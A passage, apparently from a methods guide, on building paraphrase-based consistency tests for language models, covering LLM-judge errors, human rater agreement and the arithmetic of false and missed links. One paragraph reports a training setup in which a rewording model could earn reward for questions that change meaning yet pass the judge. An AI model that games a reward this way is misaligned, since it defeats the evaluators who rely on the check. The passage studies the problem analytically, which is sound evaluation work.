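These figures are probably worse than a tester would see with ordinary rewordings, for three reasons:

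- Zinkovich and colleagues took 210 of the pairs from those that had already received the top score from a judge, because most of the errors were there.
- They deliberately included 60 rewordings that were more than twice as long as the original.
- They did not count a rewording as valid if it changed a capital letter or the final punctuation. That is a reasonable rule for their purpose, but such a change rarely affects the meaning, so some of the "false" links may be equivalent by the definition that matters for a consistency test.

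The filtered results, by contrast, may overstate how well the filters would do on new pairs, because Zinkovich and colleagues chose the similarity threshold on the same 310 pairs they used to test the filters.

The yes/no question had been the best prompt in an earlier benchmark, *PARAPHRASUS* (2024), which also warns that a model's results on one paraphrase dataset can be a misleading guide to its performance on others. Later results support this warning. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), language-model judges and an NLI filter screened reworded questions, and people then checked about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the automatic decisions on 92.4% of the pairs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on up to 98.0% of those from three other question sets.

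Filtering worked much worse for robot instructions. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, had a language model reword the commands for a simulated robot arm. They kept a rewording only if a separate judge rated it equivalent and its embedding was close enough to the original. One author then read 240 of the accepted rewordings and judged that 78 (32%) changed the task. That author knew what the team hoped to find, and a second reader might have been more lenient, but even half that rate would be a serious problem.

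A judge can also be too strict. *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) used GPT-5 to decide whether questions matched their database queries. GPT-5 agreed with people on 70% of 30 samples, and it mostly erred by rejecting good pairs. That sample is tiny, but together with the other results it suggests that a judge's error rate depends heavily on the task, so the only way to know the rate for a new test is to have people check some of its pairs.

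### When the judge and the tested model share a blind spot

The judge and the model under test are both language models. They may have learned from similar text and may misread the same sentences, which makes the screening partly circular and can distort the test.

A language-model judge can accept two prompts as equivalent when they are not. Suppose it treats "before 2030" and "by the end of 2030" as the same deadline. A tested model that makes the same error will give both questions the same probability and pass. A model that distinguishes the deadlines will give the later one a higher probability and fail. The test then penalizes the better model and makes models that resemble the judge look more consistent than they are.

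The second is that the wording causes the judge to reject a true link. If the same wording also causes the tested model to make errors, the judge has removed the pairs that would have exposed an inconsistency. Measured inconsistency then falls even though the model has not improved.

The best evidence for the second problem comes from tests of grammar. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) studied pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, where native speakers are supposed to prefer one sentence. About 20 people judged each of the 348 English pairs, and 12 judged each of the 1,693 Quebec French pairs. Tang and Qu used three recent language models to check whether the intended sentence in each pair was the better one, then tested ten smaller open models.

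The main filter used Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rated each sentence separately and flagged a pair if the intended sentence did not score higher. Among pairs whose label most people supported, Tang and Qu found that the tested models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs the filter flagged than on those it accepted. Removing all the flagged pairs raised accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random made no difference. In a later Dutch test, with the method fixed in advance, the gap between accepted and flagged pairs was 13.4 points.

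Some items are hard for everyone, so shared blind spots don't account for all of that gap. Pairs that a single human judge rejected were also harder for the models, by 13.7 points. But the gap was larger for each of the seven automatic checks that Tang and Qu tried in the main study, so the checkers' mistakes seem to overlap with those of the tested models. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed.

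Choosing the better of two sentences is a different task from deciding whether two prompts are equivalent, so the 18.9 points can't be assumed to hold for paraphrases. The mechanism requires only that the judge and the tested model tend to fail on the same wordings, which seems at least as likely for paraphrases. A tester can check for this by having people read a sample of the pairs that the judge rejected. If many of those pairs are in fact equivalent and the tested model fails on them unusually often, the judge's rejections are making the model look more consistent than it is.

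The first problem becomes worse if a program searches for prompts that pass the judge and make the model fail. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to reword factual questions this way. A rewording received no reward if the judge, DeepSeek-V3, classified its meaning as changed, and extra reward if a question-answering model then answered it wrongly. The aim was to find true paraphrases that expose weak knowledge, but a rewording that changes the question and still passes the judge can receive the same reward, because a correct answer to the new question counts as wrong.

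Their results give a rough idea of how often an accepted rewording changed the question. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to one accepted rewording for 8.3% of the questions it had first answered correctly. If a rewording had changed the question, GPT-5 would normally have answered the new question and been marked wrong. So the share of questions changed by their rewording is probably not much above 8%, at least among the questions GPT-5 knew.

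DeepSeek-V3 failed on 46% of the questions it had first answered correctly. Rewordings wrongly judged equivalent can explain only a small part of that. DeepSeek-V3 was also the judge that accepted these rewordings, and a model that judges two questions equivalent but answers them differently is inconsistent even if its judgement was wrong. Random variation between runs may account for some of the failures.

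### Requiring several judges to agree

One remedy is to accept a pair only if several judges accept it. Suppose a tester has 800 true pairs and 200 false ones, and each judge accepts 95% of the true pairs and 30% of the false ones. The table compares the results if the judges err independently with the results if every judge accepts the same 30 false pairs.

| Judges that must all accept | True pairs kept | False pairs kept, independent errors | False pairs kept, shared errors |
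|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 722 | 18 | 35 |
| 3 | 686 | 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 479 | 0 | 30 |

With independent errors, three judges cut the false-link rate from 7.3% to 0.8% but raise the number of missed links from 40 to 114. With shared errors, the false-link rate falls only to 4.3%. Adding more judges then raises the rate again, to 5.9% with ten judges, because they keep discarding true pairs while the 30 false ones remain.

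On the mathematics problems in *Same Question, Different Answers*, agreement with people rose from 92.4% to about 97.7% when the pipeline kept a rewording only if all the judges accepted it. If those figures describe the pairs that the pipeline kept, the false-link rate fell by more than two thirds, and the judges' errors on those problems must then have been largely independent.

Chejarla reports more complete results, though again for answers. The experiments compared a model's original answer with its answer to a reworded prompt and with an answer from another developer's model. Across six question sets, 23.6% of the original answers were wrong. When all three answers agreed, 5.4% were wrong. However, requiring unanimous agreement excluded about 13% of the correct original answers and kept 16% of the wrong ones.

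When a model was wrong, a second sample from the same model repeated the wrong answer 41% to 77% of the time, depending on the question set. A model from another developer repeated it 19% to 44% of the time, but it also agreed less often with right answers. This suggests that using another developer's model as a second equivalence judge will remove more false links than running the first judge again, but will also remove more true ones.

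Other studies found errors that were harder to remove. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports on a filter for answers to financial questions that kept an item only if the answers to several variants agreed. The filter kept 90% of the items and 60% of the errors, so the error rate fell by only a third. Most of the remaining errors were the same wrong answer given to every variant. A stricter threshold did not remove them, and neither did combining models, because models from different developers made the same mistakes.

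In Tang and Qu's study, a majority vote of three language models was no better than the best single model at finding bad labels on English sentence pairs. The vote caught 11% of the pairs whose label lacked majority support among people, while a single person caught 47%. One pair it missed was "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from". The first was labeled the better sentence, but people split evenly. Rejecting a pair when any one of the three models objected would have caught more bad pairs, but would also have rejected more good ones.

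The vote still agreed with the human majority on 94.9% of the English pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. Most of the labels were right, so a checker that rarely rejected one could agree with people nearly all the time. A judge that accepts almost every paraphrase will also show high agreement if most of the paraphrases are valid. Testers should therefore report how many of the known bad pairs a judge rejected, along with its overall agreement.

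A second judge cannot replace people in measuring how many bad paraphrases the first judge lets through. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* used GPT-4o-mini to screen the paraphrases and GPT-5-mini to score them again, and it treats the share that GPT-5-mini rejected as an upper limit on the share of bad paraphrases that got through. This holds only if GPT-5-mini catches every bad paraphrase. Both judges come from OpenAI, so they may well miss the same changes in meaning, and a bad paraphrase that both accept is not counted in the rejected share.

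## Human judgement of equivalence

Researchers grade classifiers and language-model judges against human labels, so people ultimately decide whether two prompts are equivalent. But people disagree with one another, and their judgements depend on what the tester asks.

### The question put to the raters

Researchers give annotators different instructions. For *Same Question, Different Answers*, five annotators decided whether two questions "ask the exact same thing", meaning that either could replace the other without changing the answer. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, had people score paraphrases from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). For questions with added typos, they asked whether the question still had enough information to lead to the same correct answer. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*,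 used entailment labels. Their annotators read a context and a statement, then judged whether the statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

The table gives the verdicts that a careful reader might reach on two pairs.

| Instruction | "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?" / "… by the end of 2030?" | "Did Trump win in 2024?" / "Did Harris lose in 2024?" |
|---|---|---|
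| Do they ask the exact same thing? | No | Arguable |
| How good is the paraphrase, from 1 to 5? | 4 | 3 |
| Does a yes to one guarantee a yes to the other? | Only from the first to the second | Both ways, if only these two could win |
| Do they have the same correct answer? | Yes, unless the first landing comes in 2030 | Yes |

The five-point scale is the least suitable for a consistency test because it combines meaning and style in one score. A rater might give a 4 because a sentence is clumsy or because a deadline moved by a year. The Mars pair could therefore pass the cutoff of 4 that Jang and colleagues used for BECEL.

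Finer scales can also be harder to apply. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people used a five-level scale to grade how far a model had corrected its answers. They agreed on only 68% of cases, so the analysis used a two-way distinction instead.

Graded labels work better when each level has a definition. *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026) sorts pairs of biopsy phrases into "exact", "same concept", "similar enough" and "different". It counts the first three as matches, which is reasonable for extracting facts from reports. A consistency test should leave out "similar enough" pairs, because they match only after some inference.

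A list of forbidden changes also helps. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026), a clinician rejected any reworded medical question that changed a diagnosis, drug, symptom, test result, severity or time. For forecasting questions, the list would include changes to the source, the cutoff time and the exceptions.

Raters should see exactly the text the model will receive. If they read only the titles of forecasting questions, they will miss conflicts between the titles and the detailed criteria, like the one in the Mars record.

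### Cohen's kappa

Two raters who accept nearly every pair will agree most of the time even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *Beyond kappa* explains, it compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected if the two raters' verdicts were unrelated, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs, nearly all of them equivalent.

| | B accepts | B rejects |
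|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 93 | 3 |
| **A rejects** | 3 | 1 |

They agree on 94 pairs, so pₒ is 0.94. Each accepts 96% of the pairs, so by chance they would both accept 0.96 × 0.96 of them and both reject 0.04 × 0.04, which gives a pₑ of about 0.923. Kappa is therefore 0.017/0.077, or about 0.22. If they had both accepted 47 pairs and both rejected 47, with the same six disagreements, kappa would be 0.88.

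*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a real case in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those agreements were "yes". Splitting the agreements almost evenly, into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", raised kappa to 0.77. Kappa can be negative even when raw agreement is high, as in an example in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*.

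For a consistency test, kappa's low value is a useful warning, because the raters' job is to find the bad pairs and they agreed on only one of the seven that either of them rejected. Statisticians, though, often treat the low value as a defect. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a more stable measure, AC1, which is about 0.94 for the table above.

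Reporting agreement on each verdict separately is clearer. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) credits this idea to Cicchetti and Feinstein. In the example, when one rater accepted a pair, the other also accepted it 97% of the time, but when one rejected a pair, the other also rejected it only 25% of the time.

### Two studies in Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues measured how much models' accuracy falls when typos, padding or paraphrases change the questions in standard benchmarks. They used human raters in two studies, one on damaged words and one on paraphrases.

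The first covered the four changes most likely to harm a question: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. Three experts judged 35 pairs for each combination of benchmark and change. Their raw agreement was 0.892, with a kappa of 0.714. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for any number of raters, was 0.833. GPT-5 judged the pairs under the same instructions and agreed with the experts 94.0% of the time.

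GPT-5 also judged a larger set of 2,400 pairs and found only five damaged questions. Typically, the change had broken up a phrase such as "greater than".

These results are hard to reconcile. If the agreement figures describe the yes/no verdicts, a raw agreement of 0.892 and a kappa of 0.714 imply that each expert rejected roughly a quarter of the pairs. A judge that rejected almost none would then agree with the experts about 75% of the time, not 94%. The figures may also cover the type of damage, which the experts recorded for each rejected pair. Romanou and colleagues report GPT-5's rejection rate but not the experts' rate, which is the one needed to tell how many pairs were bad.

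In the second study, three AI experts scored paraphrases written by GPT-4o. About 98% of the scores were 4 or 5. Romanou and colleagues mixed in deliberately bad paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, to make sure the raters used the whole scale. The raters gave identical scores 90.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.781 and an alpha of 0.836. Both measures penalized large differences in score more than small ones.

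Planted pairs are a good way to catch careless raters, but they can inflate kappa. If the two raters in the earlier example also saw five planted pairs and rejected all of them, kappa would rise from 0.22 to 0.64, even though the raters would still disagree about the same real pairs. Agreement should therefore be calculated without the planted pairs.

GPT-4o also scored the paraphrases, and its score matched the experts' rounded average 83.3% of the time. But the rank correlation between its scores and theirs was only 0.447, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A tester therefore can't rely on GPT-4o's lowest scores to find the paraphrases that people would trust least. The low correlation doesn't prove that GPT-4o misses serious errors, because correlations tend to be low when nearly all scores are 4 or 5.

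### What 100 labels per pair reveal

Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 NLI pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. In one pair, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the original annotators said the statement followed, but 93 of the 100 new ones said it did not. The new annotators split 50–50 on another pair, in which a person is gliding with a huge parachute and the statement is that the person is "falling to safety".

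Extra labels corrected a mistake in the first case. In the second, they showed that the disagreement was real, perhaps because "falling to safety" suggests an emergency to some readers and an ordinary descent to others.

The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the pairs from one source and 32% from the other. These pairs were unusually disputed, so the share in an ordinary collection would be much lower. A small panel is unreliable on disputed pairs. If 60% of all readers would accept a pair, a panel of three will reject it by majority vote about 35% of the time.

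Words such as "not", "every", "most" and "only" change what a sentence implies, but they only weakly predicted which pairs people disputed in Choi's (2026) *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, which tagged these words and related structures in the same 3,113 pairs. Sorting the statements into four logical classes explained just 3.3% to 3.6% of the variation in disagreement. A classifier using 20 such features was given one pair from the more disputed half and one from the less disputed half, and could tell which was which about 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

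Choi's result may understate the effect of logical structure, because the sample left out the pairs that people found easy and the tagger didn't mark conditionals. But the effect would have to be many times larger to be useful for screening. Logical words still need checking, because raters can all accept a badly placed "not".

### Why raters disagree

Annotators' votes can split because of mistakes or reasonable differences, and *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to separate the two. Four annotators labeled 500 of these NLI pairs and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons without knowing who had written them. A label counted as an error if the annotators who chose it rejected all their own reasons for it.

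In one example, the context was that a newspaper price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the statement was that it could be as much as $5. One annotator chose "entailment" and another chose "contradiction". Both later rejected their own labels, although two colleagues found the reason for "contradiction" acceptable. Only "neutral" remained, because the context gives no maximum price.

Across the 500 pairs, annotators withdrew 129 of their 878 labels (15%). Removing these raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, and keeping only the labels that colleagues accepted raised it to 0.69. Part of the second increase is automatic, because removing unpopular labels increases agreement. Many pairs still had more than one defensible label.

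Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to separate three causes of disagreement, all of which contributed: ambiguous items, lasting differences between raters, and momentary lapses. When annotators judged one another's reasons, some were consistently stricter than others, and this affected the judgements about as much as differences between the items did. The size of that effect is uncertain because there were only four annotators, but it is large enough to be worth checking for.

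A yes/no question can also make raters who agree appear to disagree. Two raters may both think that a pair is equivalent on one reading but not on another, yet one answers yes and the other no. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends letting raters choose every reasonable answer or adding a "maybe" option. Allowing for several reasonable answers can change which automatic judge seems best. In the paper's test on toxic comments, the judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for them.

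Each cause needs a different remedy.

| Cause | How to recognize it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | The rater withdraws the label on a second look or misses obvious planted pairs | Discard the label and have someone else judge the pair |
| Ambiguous prompt | Raters describe different readings and accept each other's as reasonable | Rewrite the prompt and judge the pair again |
| Different standards | One rater is stricter across many pairs | Adjudicate, add the ruling to the instructions, and relabel similar pairs |
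| Vague boundary | Raters understand the prompts in the same way but disagree about whether a small difference matters | Keep a graded label, such as the share who accept the pair, and don't count a failure as a strict contradiction |

### A protocol for labeling pairs

Two people should label every pair independently, and at least one of them should have no stake in the result. When only one person labels the pairs, as with Gebele and Matthes's market matches, nobody can tell whether a label reflects a clear case or that person's own standard.

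Neither rater should see the tested model's answers. A rater who knows that the model gave 0.4 to one prompt and 0.7 to the other may search for a difference that would justify the gap. Failed pairs would then get more scrutiny than passed ones, and the model would look more consistent than it is. The raters also shouldn't see similarity scores or automatic judges' verdicts.

Alkaeed and colleagues hid the judges' verdicts from their clinician during the first review. The clinician then re-examined the 23 pairs that the judges had rejected and reinstated eight. This second review could recover missed links but not remove false ones, because it included no pairs that the judges had accepted. A fairer review would include some accepted pairs and some rejected ones.

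For yes/no prompts, raters need five options:

- The prompts are equivalent.
- A yes to the first guarantees a yes to the second.
- A yes to the second guarantees a yes to the first.
- Neither guarantees the other.
- It depends on interpretation.

A rater who chooses the last option should write down the readings that lead to different verdicts. A rater who decides that the prompts aren't equivalent should describe a case in which they have different correct answers, as a language-model judge should.

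The tester should mix in pairs known not to be equivalent. Nie and colleagues used easy check items for about 10% of their labeling and blocked anyone who scored below 75% on them. For equivalence, the planted pairs should be near misses that differ in a deadline, a data source or the scope of "not", because even a careless rater will reject two unrelated questions. Ten planted pairs are too few to show that a rater is reliable. A rater who misses a quarter of such pairs has about a 6% chance of catching all ten, but less than a 0.02% chance of catching all of 30.

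After calculating agreement, the tester sends every split decision to an adjudicator who did not label the pair and who sees the raters' reasons but not their names. Equivalence is a claim about every possible case, so the adjudicator should reject a pair if there is one valid counterexample, even if most raters missed it. If the counterexample depends on an unusual reading, the adjudicator should mark the pair as ambiguous and have it rewritten. The tester should keep the original labels so that others can see how much the adjudicator changed.

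### Cost and coverage

The cost of human labels depends mostly on how much care each one takes.

| Study | What people did | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Chose one of a few labels | Typically 10 to 13 seconds and up to 5 cents per label |
| Weber-Genzel and colleagues | Labeled, gave reasons and reviewed them | 41 hours per annotator for 500 pairs, or about 5 minutes per pair |
| Alkaeed and colleagues | One clinician checked medical questions | Three weeks for 1,776 pairs |

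Ten seconds is too short to compare two sets of detailed criteria. At one minute per pair, two raters would need a combined 670 hours or so for the 20,000 candidates in the earlier record-linkage example. They could read the 1,017 automatic links in 34 hours, not counting adjudication. A language-model judge could read all 20,000 in much less time, but people would still have to check a sample to measure its errors.

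The practical approach is to have software search the whole pool and people read every pair that will enter the test. If there are too many pairs to read, people can read a random sample to estimate how many false links remain.

Finding missed links by hand is much less efficient. In the same example, 97 true matches are among the 18,983 candidates that the program did not link automatically, so a random sample of 200 would contain about one. Of those matches, 94 are among the 1,842 candidates between the two thresholds, so a sample of 200 from that group would contain about ten.

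## How wrong and missing pairs change the inconsistency rate

Even after people have checked the links between prompts, a test usually includes some wrongly linked pairs and misses some related ones. These two kinds of error often push the inconsistency rate in opposite directions, by amounts that can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### A formula for the measured rate

If a share f of the N pairs in a test are false links, the test has fN false links and (1 − f)N truly related pairs.

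Let I be the true inconsistency rate, the share of truly related pairs on which the model's answers do not fit together. Those pairs produce (1 − f)N × I failed checks. Let D be the share of false links on which the answers fail the check. Those pairs produce another fN × D failures, and none of these is an inconsistency. Adding the two numbers and dividing by N gives the measured inconsistency rate:

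M = (1 − f)I + fD

Suppose a test has 2,000 pairs and 5% of them are false links (f). The model fails 2% of the true pairs (I) and 60% of the false links (D), which is 38 of the 1,900 true pairs and 60 of the 100 false links. The measured rate M is therefore 98 out of 2,000, or 4.9%. This is more than twice the true rate, and 61% of the failures are false alarms.

The formula only counts failures, so it holds whatever caused the linking errors. However, random variation and mistakes in comparing answers also count toward I unless the tester deals with them separately.

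Subtracting I from both sides gives the size of the error:

M − I = f(D − I)

The formula does not include the number of pairs, so a larger test does not help. With the same f, I and D, 200,000 pairs would still give about 4.9%.

D depends on the model as well as on the pairs. The two Mars questions have different deadlines, so a forecaster who thinks a first landing during 2030 is quite likely will give clearly different answers, such as the earlier 0.4 and 0.7, and fail. A forecaster who thinks it unlikely might answer 0.40 and 0.42, which is within the tolerance, and pass.

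### Why consistent models suffer most

The table keeps f at 5% and D at 60% in the 2,000-pair test and changes only the true inconsistency rate.

| True rate (I) | Real inconsistencies | False alarms | Measured rate (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 3.0% |
| 2% | 38 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 10% | 190 | 60 | 12.5% |
| 30% | 570 | 60 | 31.5% |

Pairing errors barely affect the measured inconsistency rate of a model whose true rate is 30%, but if a model is perfectly consistent, every failure it is scored for comes from prompts wrongly marked as equivalent. Screening for a rare disease has the same problem, since even an accurate test can produce more false positives than real cases.

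False links also make progress look smaller than it is. If a developer halves a model's true rate from 2% to 1%, the measured rate falls from 4.9% to 3.95%, which looks like an improvement of about a fifth.

To keep M within a tenth of the true value, the tester can allow about 200 false links in 2,000 pairs when I is 30%, but only about seven when I is 2%. A test with few enough false links for older, less consistent models may therefore have too many for newer ones.

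Doidge and Harron's guide to linkage errors in medical research, *Reflections on modern methods* (2019), points out that many linkage methods aim for very high precision, so false links are often rare enough to ignore. Ignoring wrong pairs is risky when measuring inconsistency, because even with 99% precision, a model with I = 2% and D = 60% has a measured rate of about 2.6%, which is 29% too high.

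Pairs wrongly marked as equivalent can also hide inconsistency. If the model's answers are scored as inconsistent less often on these pairs than on truly equivalent ones, the measured rate is lower than the true rate. This can happen when the wrong pairs are near-copies with a small change that the model overlooks, while the true paraphrases differ a lot in wording. For example, if 20% of pairs are wrong, and answers are scored as inconsistent on 10% of those and 30% of the truly equivalent pairs, the measured rate is 26% instead of 30%.

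When a model is mostly consistent, false links can raise the measured inconsistency rate much more than they can lower it. If the share of linked pairs that are false is f = 5% and the true inconsistency rate is I = 2%, false links can lower the measured rate to 1.9% at most, but they can raise it to 6.9%.

### How the more consistent model can rank lower

Testers often care more about which model does better than about the exact rate. False links can change that ranking because D usually differs between models, since some are better at noticing that two similar questions differ. If D were the same for every model, false links would shrink the differences between models but not change their order.

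| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True inconsistency rate (I) | 2% | 3% |
| Disagreement on false links (D) | 60% | 20% |
| Failures from true pairs, as a share of the test | 1.90% | 2.85% |
| Failures from false links, as a share of the test | 3.00% | 1.00% |
| Measured rate (M) | 4.90% | 3.85% |

Model A is more consistent, but it looks worse because it gives different answers to different questions. The ranking reverses when false links make up more than about 2.4% of the pairs. *FormInv* found a higher rate of wrong paraphrases in MathCheck, 3.1%.

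A forecaster that answers 50% to every question gets a perfect inconsistency score of 0% on a paraphrase test, because its answers never differ. A forecaster that answers all equivalent prompts consistently and also notices real differences scores 3%, because it gives different answers to some pairs that were wrongly marked as equivalent.

The columns could equally describe two versions of one model. If a developer improves version B into version A, the model becomes more consistent and better informed, but it scores as less consistent on the test. A related danger is that a model trained to lower M can do so by ignoring real differences between questions.

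False links can also create apparent differences between topics. Doidge and Harron stress that the bias depends on how linking errors are distributed as well as how many there are. Suppose half of the 2,000 pairs are simple factual questions and half are forecasting questions with long criteria. False links make up 1% of the factual pairs and 9% of the forecasting pairs, and the model has I = 2% and D = 60% on both. Its measured rate is 2.6% on the factual questions and 7.2% on the forecasts. A tester could easily conclude that forecasting makes the model less consistent, though only the share of false links differs.

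### Missed links as selection

Missing pairs distort the inconsistency rate when they differ from the pairs that remain. *Regression Analysis of Data Files that Are Computer Matched* (Scheuren and Winkler, 1993) describes missed links between records as "an implicit type of sampling", and the sample may not be representative.

Suppose there are 1,000 truly related pairs and the model is inconsistent on 200 of them, so the true inconsistency rate, I, is 20%. A filter keeps half of the pairs the model fails and 90% of the pairs the model passes. The test then has 100 failures and 720 passes, and the measured rate is 100/820, or about 12%.

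A filter can lower the measured inconsistency rate without using the model's answers. Strict methods tend to drop pairs with larger changes in wording, and the rate falls if those are also the pairs that make the model contradict itself.

Write I′ for the inconsistency rate on the true pairs that the filter keeps. In terms of odds,

I′/(1 − I′) = I/(1 − I) × (share of failing pairs kept)/(share of passing pairs kept)

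In the example, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.5/0.9, or about 0.139. If the filter had kept the same share of both groups, the rate would not have changed, but the estimate would have been less precise because the test would have been smaller.

The same filter would reduce a true rate of 2% to about 1.1%. Missed links remove 44% of a 2% rate and 39% of a 20% rate, so unlike false links, they also distort the rates of less consistent models.

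Selection can also raise the measured inconsistency rate. A tester who searches for rewordings that make a model fail will keep a larger share of the failing pairs than of the passing ones. If the tester keeps 90% of failing pairs and half of passing ones, a true rate of 20% becomes a measured rate of 31%.

Both 12% and 31% are accurate for the pairs in the test, but reporting either as the rate for all equivalent prompts is a mistake. A tester who only wants to know how a model handles near-copies can use the strict filter without bias.

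### What a stricter filter does

When a test includes wrong pairs and also misses true ones, the formula becomes M = (1 − f)I′ + fD. The next table shows the results of applying three filters to the same 1,000 true pairs and a pool of false candidates, with I = 20% and D = 60%.

| Filter | True pairs kept | Rate on those pairs (I′) | False links kept | Measured rate (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 974 | 19.5% | 200 | 26.4% |
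| Medium | 910 | 16.5% | 60 | 19.2% |
| Strict | 820 | 12.2% | 10 | 12.8% |

The strict filter is by far the most precise, with only 1.2% false links, yet its result is the furthest from 20%. The medium filter comes close mostly by chance, because its two errors nearly cancel. They would not cancel in the same way for a model with a different D.

Robach, Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Record Linkage*, split the error in an estimated treatment effect in a similar way. One part comes from falsely linked records in the sample, and the other from the difference between the linked sample and the original population. For an inconsistency rate, the split is

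M − I = (M − I′) + (I′ − I)

For the medium filter, false links add 2.7 percentage points and selection removes 3.5, which leaves the measured rate 0.8 points too low.

Robach and colleagues warn that raising the cutoff to remove false links increases selection bias, because people with distinctive details are easier to link. The same is probably true of prompts. Two questions that mention the same obscure party and vote share are easy to match, while two vaguely worded questions are not. A strict filter may therefore leave a test made up largely of precise questions, even if users mostly ask vague ones.

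The trade-off between avoiding false links and finding true ones can be steep. Robach and colleagues compared linkage packages on simulated files. The package with the lowest share of false links (8%) found only 17% of the true ones, while more than half of the links were false from the package that found the most true links (61%).

*Matching Survey Responses to Official Records* compared people's survey reports of crimes with police records. It found that agreement between the two differed markedly depending on whether computer rules or human judgement decided what counted as a match. A model's inconsistency rate will probably also depend on how prompts are matched, so testers should not compare rates from two papers that filtered their pairs differently.

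### When the tester records the wrong relation

In the earlier election example, winning at least 300 electoral votes entails winning the presidency. A coherent forecaster might give a candidate a 55% chance of winning the presidency and a 40% chance of winning at least 300 votes. If the link between the two prompts were wrongly labeled as an equivalence, these forecasts would be counted as inconsistent.

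If the tester records the two questions as equivalent, this forecaster fails, because the betting-market formula that Paleka and colleagues use gives a violation of about 0.023, more than twice their threshold. The table compares this forecaster with two others. One gives both questions the same probability, as though no candidate could win with 270 to 299 votes, and the other gives the higher probability to the question with the larger total.

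| Recorded relation | 0.55 for winning, 0.40 for 300 votes | 0.50 for both | 0.40 for winning, 0.55 for 300 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 votes entails winning (correct) | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The questions are equivalent | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Winning entails 300 votes (reversed) | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Recording the entailment backwards is the worst of these errors. The coherent forecaster then fails and the incoherent one passes, so the verdict is wrong whenever the answers clearly differ. On reversed links, a well-informed model can have a D close to 100%. The forecaster who ignores the difference between the questions passes in every row.

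The opposite mistake, recording an equivalent pair as an entailment, does not add to f because the entailment holds. But the check then tests only one direction.

If the model is equally likely to give the higher probability to either question in an equivalent pair, a one-way check misses half of the inconsistencies, and a true rate of 20% is measured as 10%. If the model tends to give higher probabilities to one style of wording, the check could miss nearly all of the inconsistencies or almost none. Checking in both directions solves the problem.

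### Sets of paraphrases

Many tests use several paraphrases of each question. Suppose a test uses eight, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all eight are right is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so about 34% of the questions will have at least one wrong paraphrase.

The effect of wrong pairs depends on the scoring. If a set of eight paraphrases passes only when every paraphrase gets the same answer as the original, a perfectly consistent model with D = 60% will fail about 22% of the sets, because each paraphrase has a 3% chance of causing a false alarm and 1 − 0.97⁸ is about 0.22. If the score is instead the average share of paraphrases whose answers differ from the original's, the same model gets 3%.

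For a model that is inconsistent on 2% of true paraphrases, with inconsistencies again independent, false links raise the share of failed sets from 15% to 33%. Scoring whole sets strictly is attractive because it is demanding, but it requires much more accurate links than scoring pairs does.

Comparing every prompt with every other, rather than comparing each paraphrase only with the original, also raises the share of false pairs, from 5% to 8.7% for an original and eight paraphrases. These nine prompts form 36 pairs, and one wrong paraphrase makes eight of them false. Two paraphrases are equivalent only if both are right, ignoring the rare case in which both are wrong in the same way.

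Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because some questions are hard to reword. The share of sets containing a wrong paraphrase could range from 5%, if the wrong paraphrases were concentrated in as few sets as possible, to 40%, if they were spread as evenly as possible. The tester can find the actual share by recording which set each wrong paraphrase came from.

Missed links cause a different problem when the tester builds the sets by linking existing prompts. Doidge and Harron describe how a missed link splits one patient's records, so that one person admitted twice is counted as two people admitted once each. A set of prompts can split in the same way. Suppose eight prompts ask the same thing, and the model answers yes to the four that say "reach" and no to the four that say "hit". If the method fails to link the two groups, the tester sees two consistent sets of four and records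 two passes instead of one failure.

### What the statistics of linked data add

Statisticians have studied the effects of wrong links since at least 1965, when Neter, Maynes and Ramanathan examined what they do to a regression. Scheuren and Winkler explain the reasoning. Suppose one file lists companies' fuel use and another lists the value of the goods they produce, and a share h of the companies have been matched to the wrong record. If a wrongly matched value has nothing to do with the fuel use beside it, those pairs show no association, and on average

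measured slope = (1 − h) × true slope + h × 0

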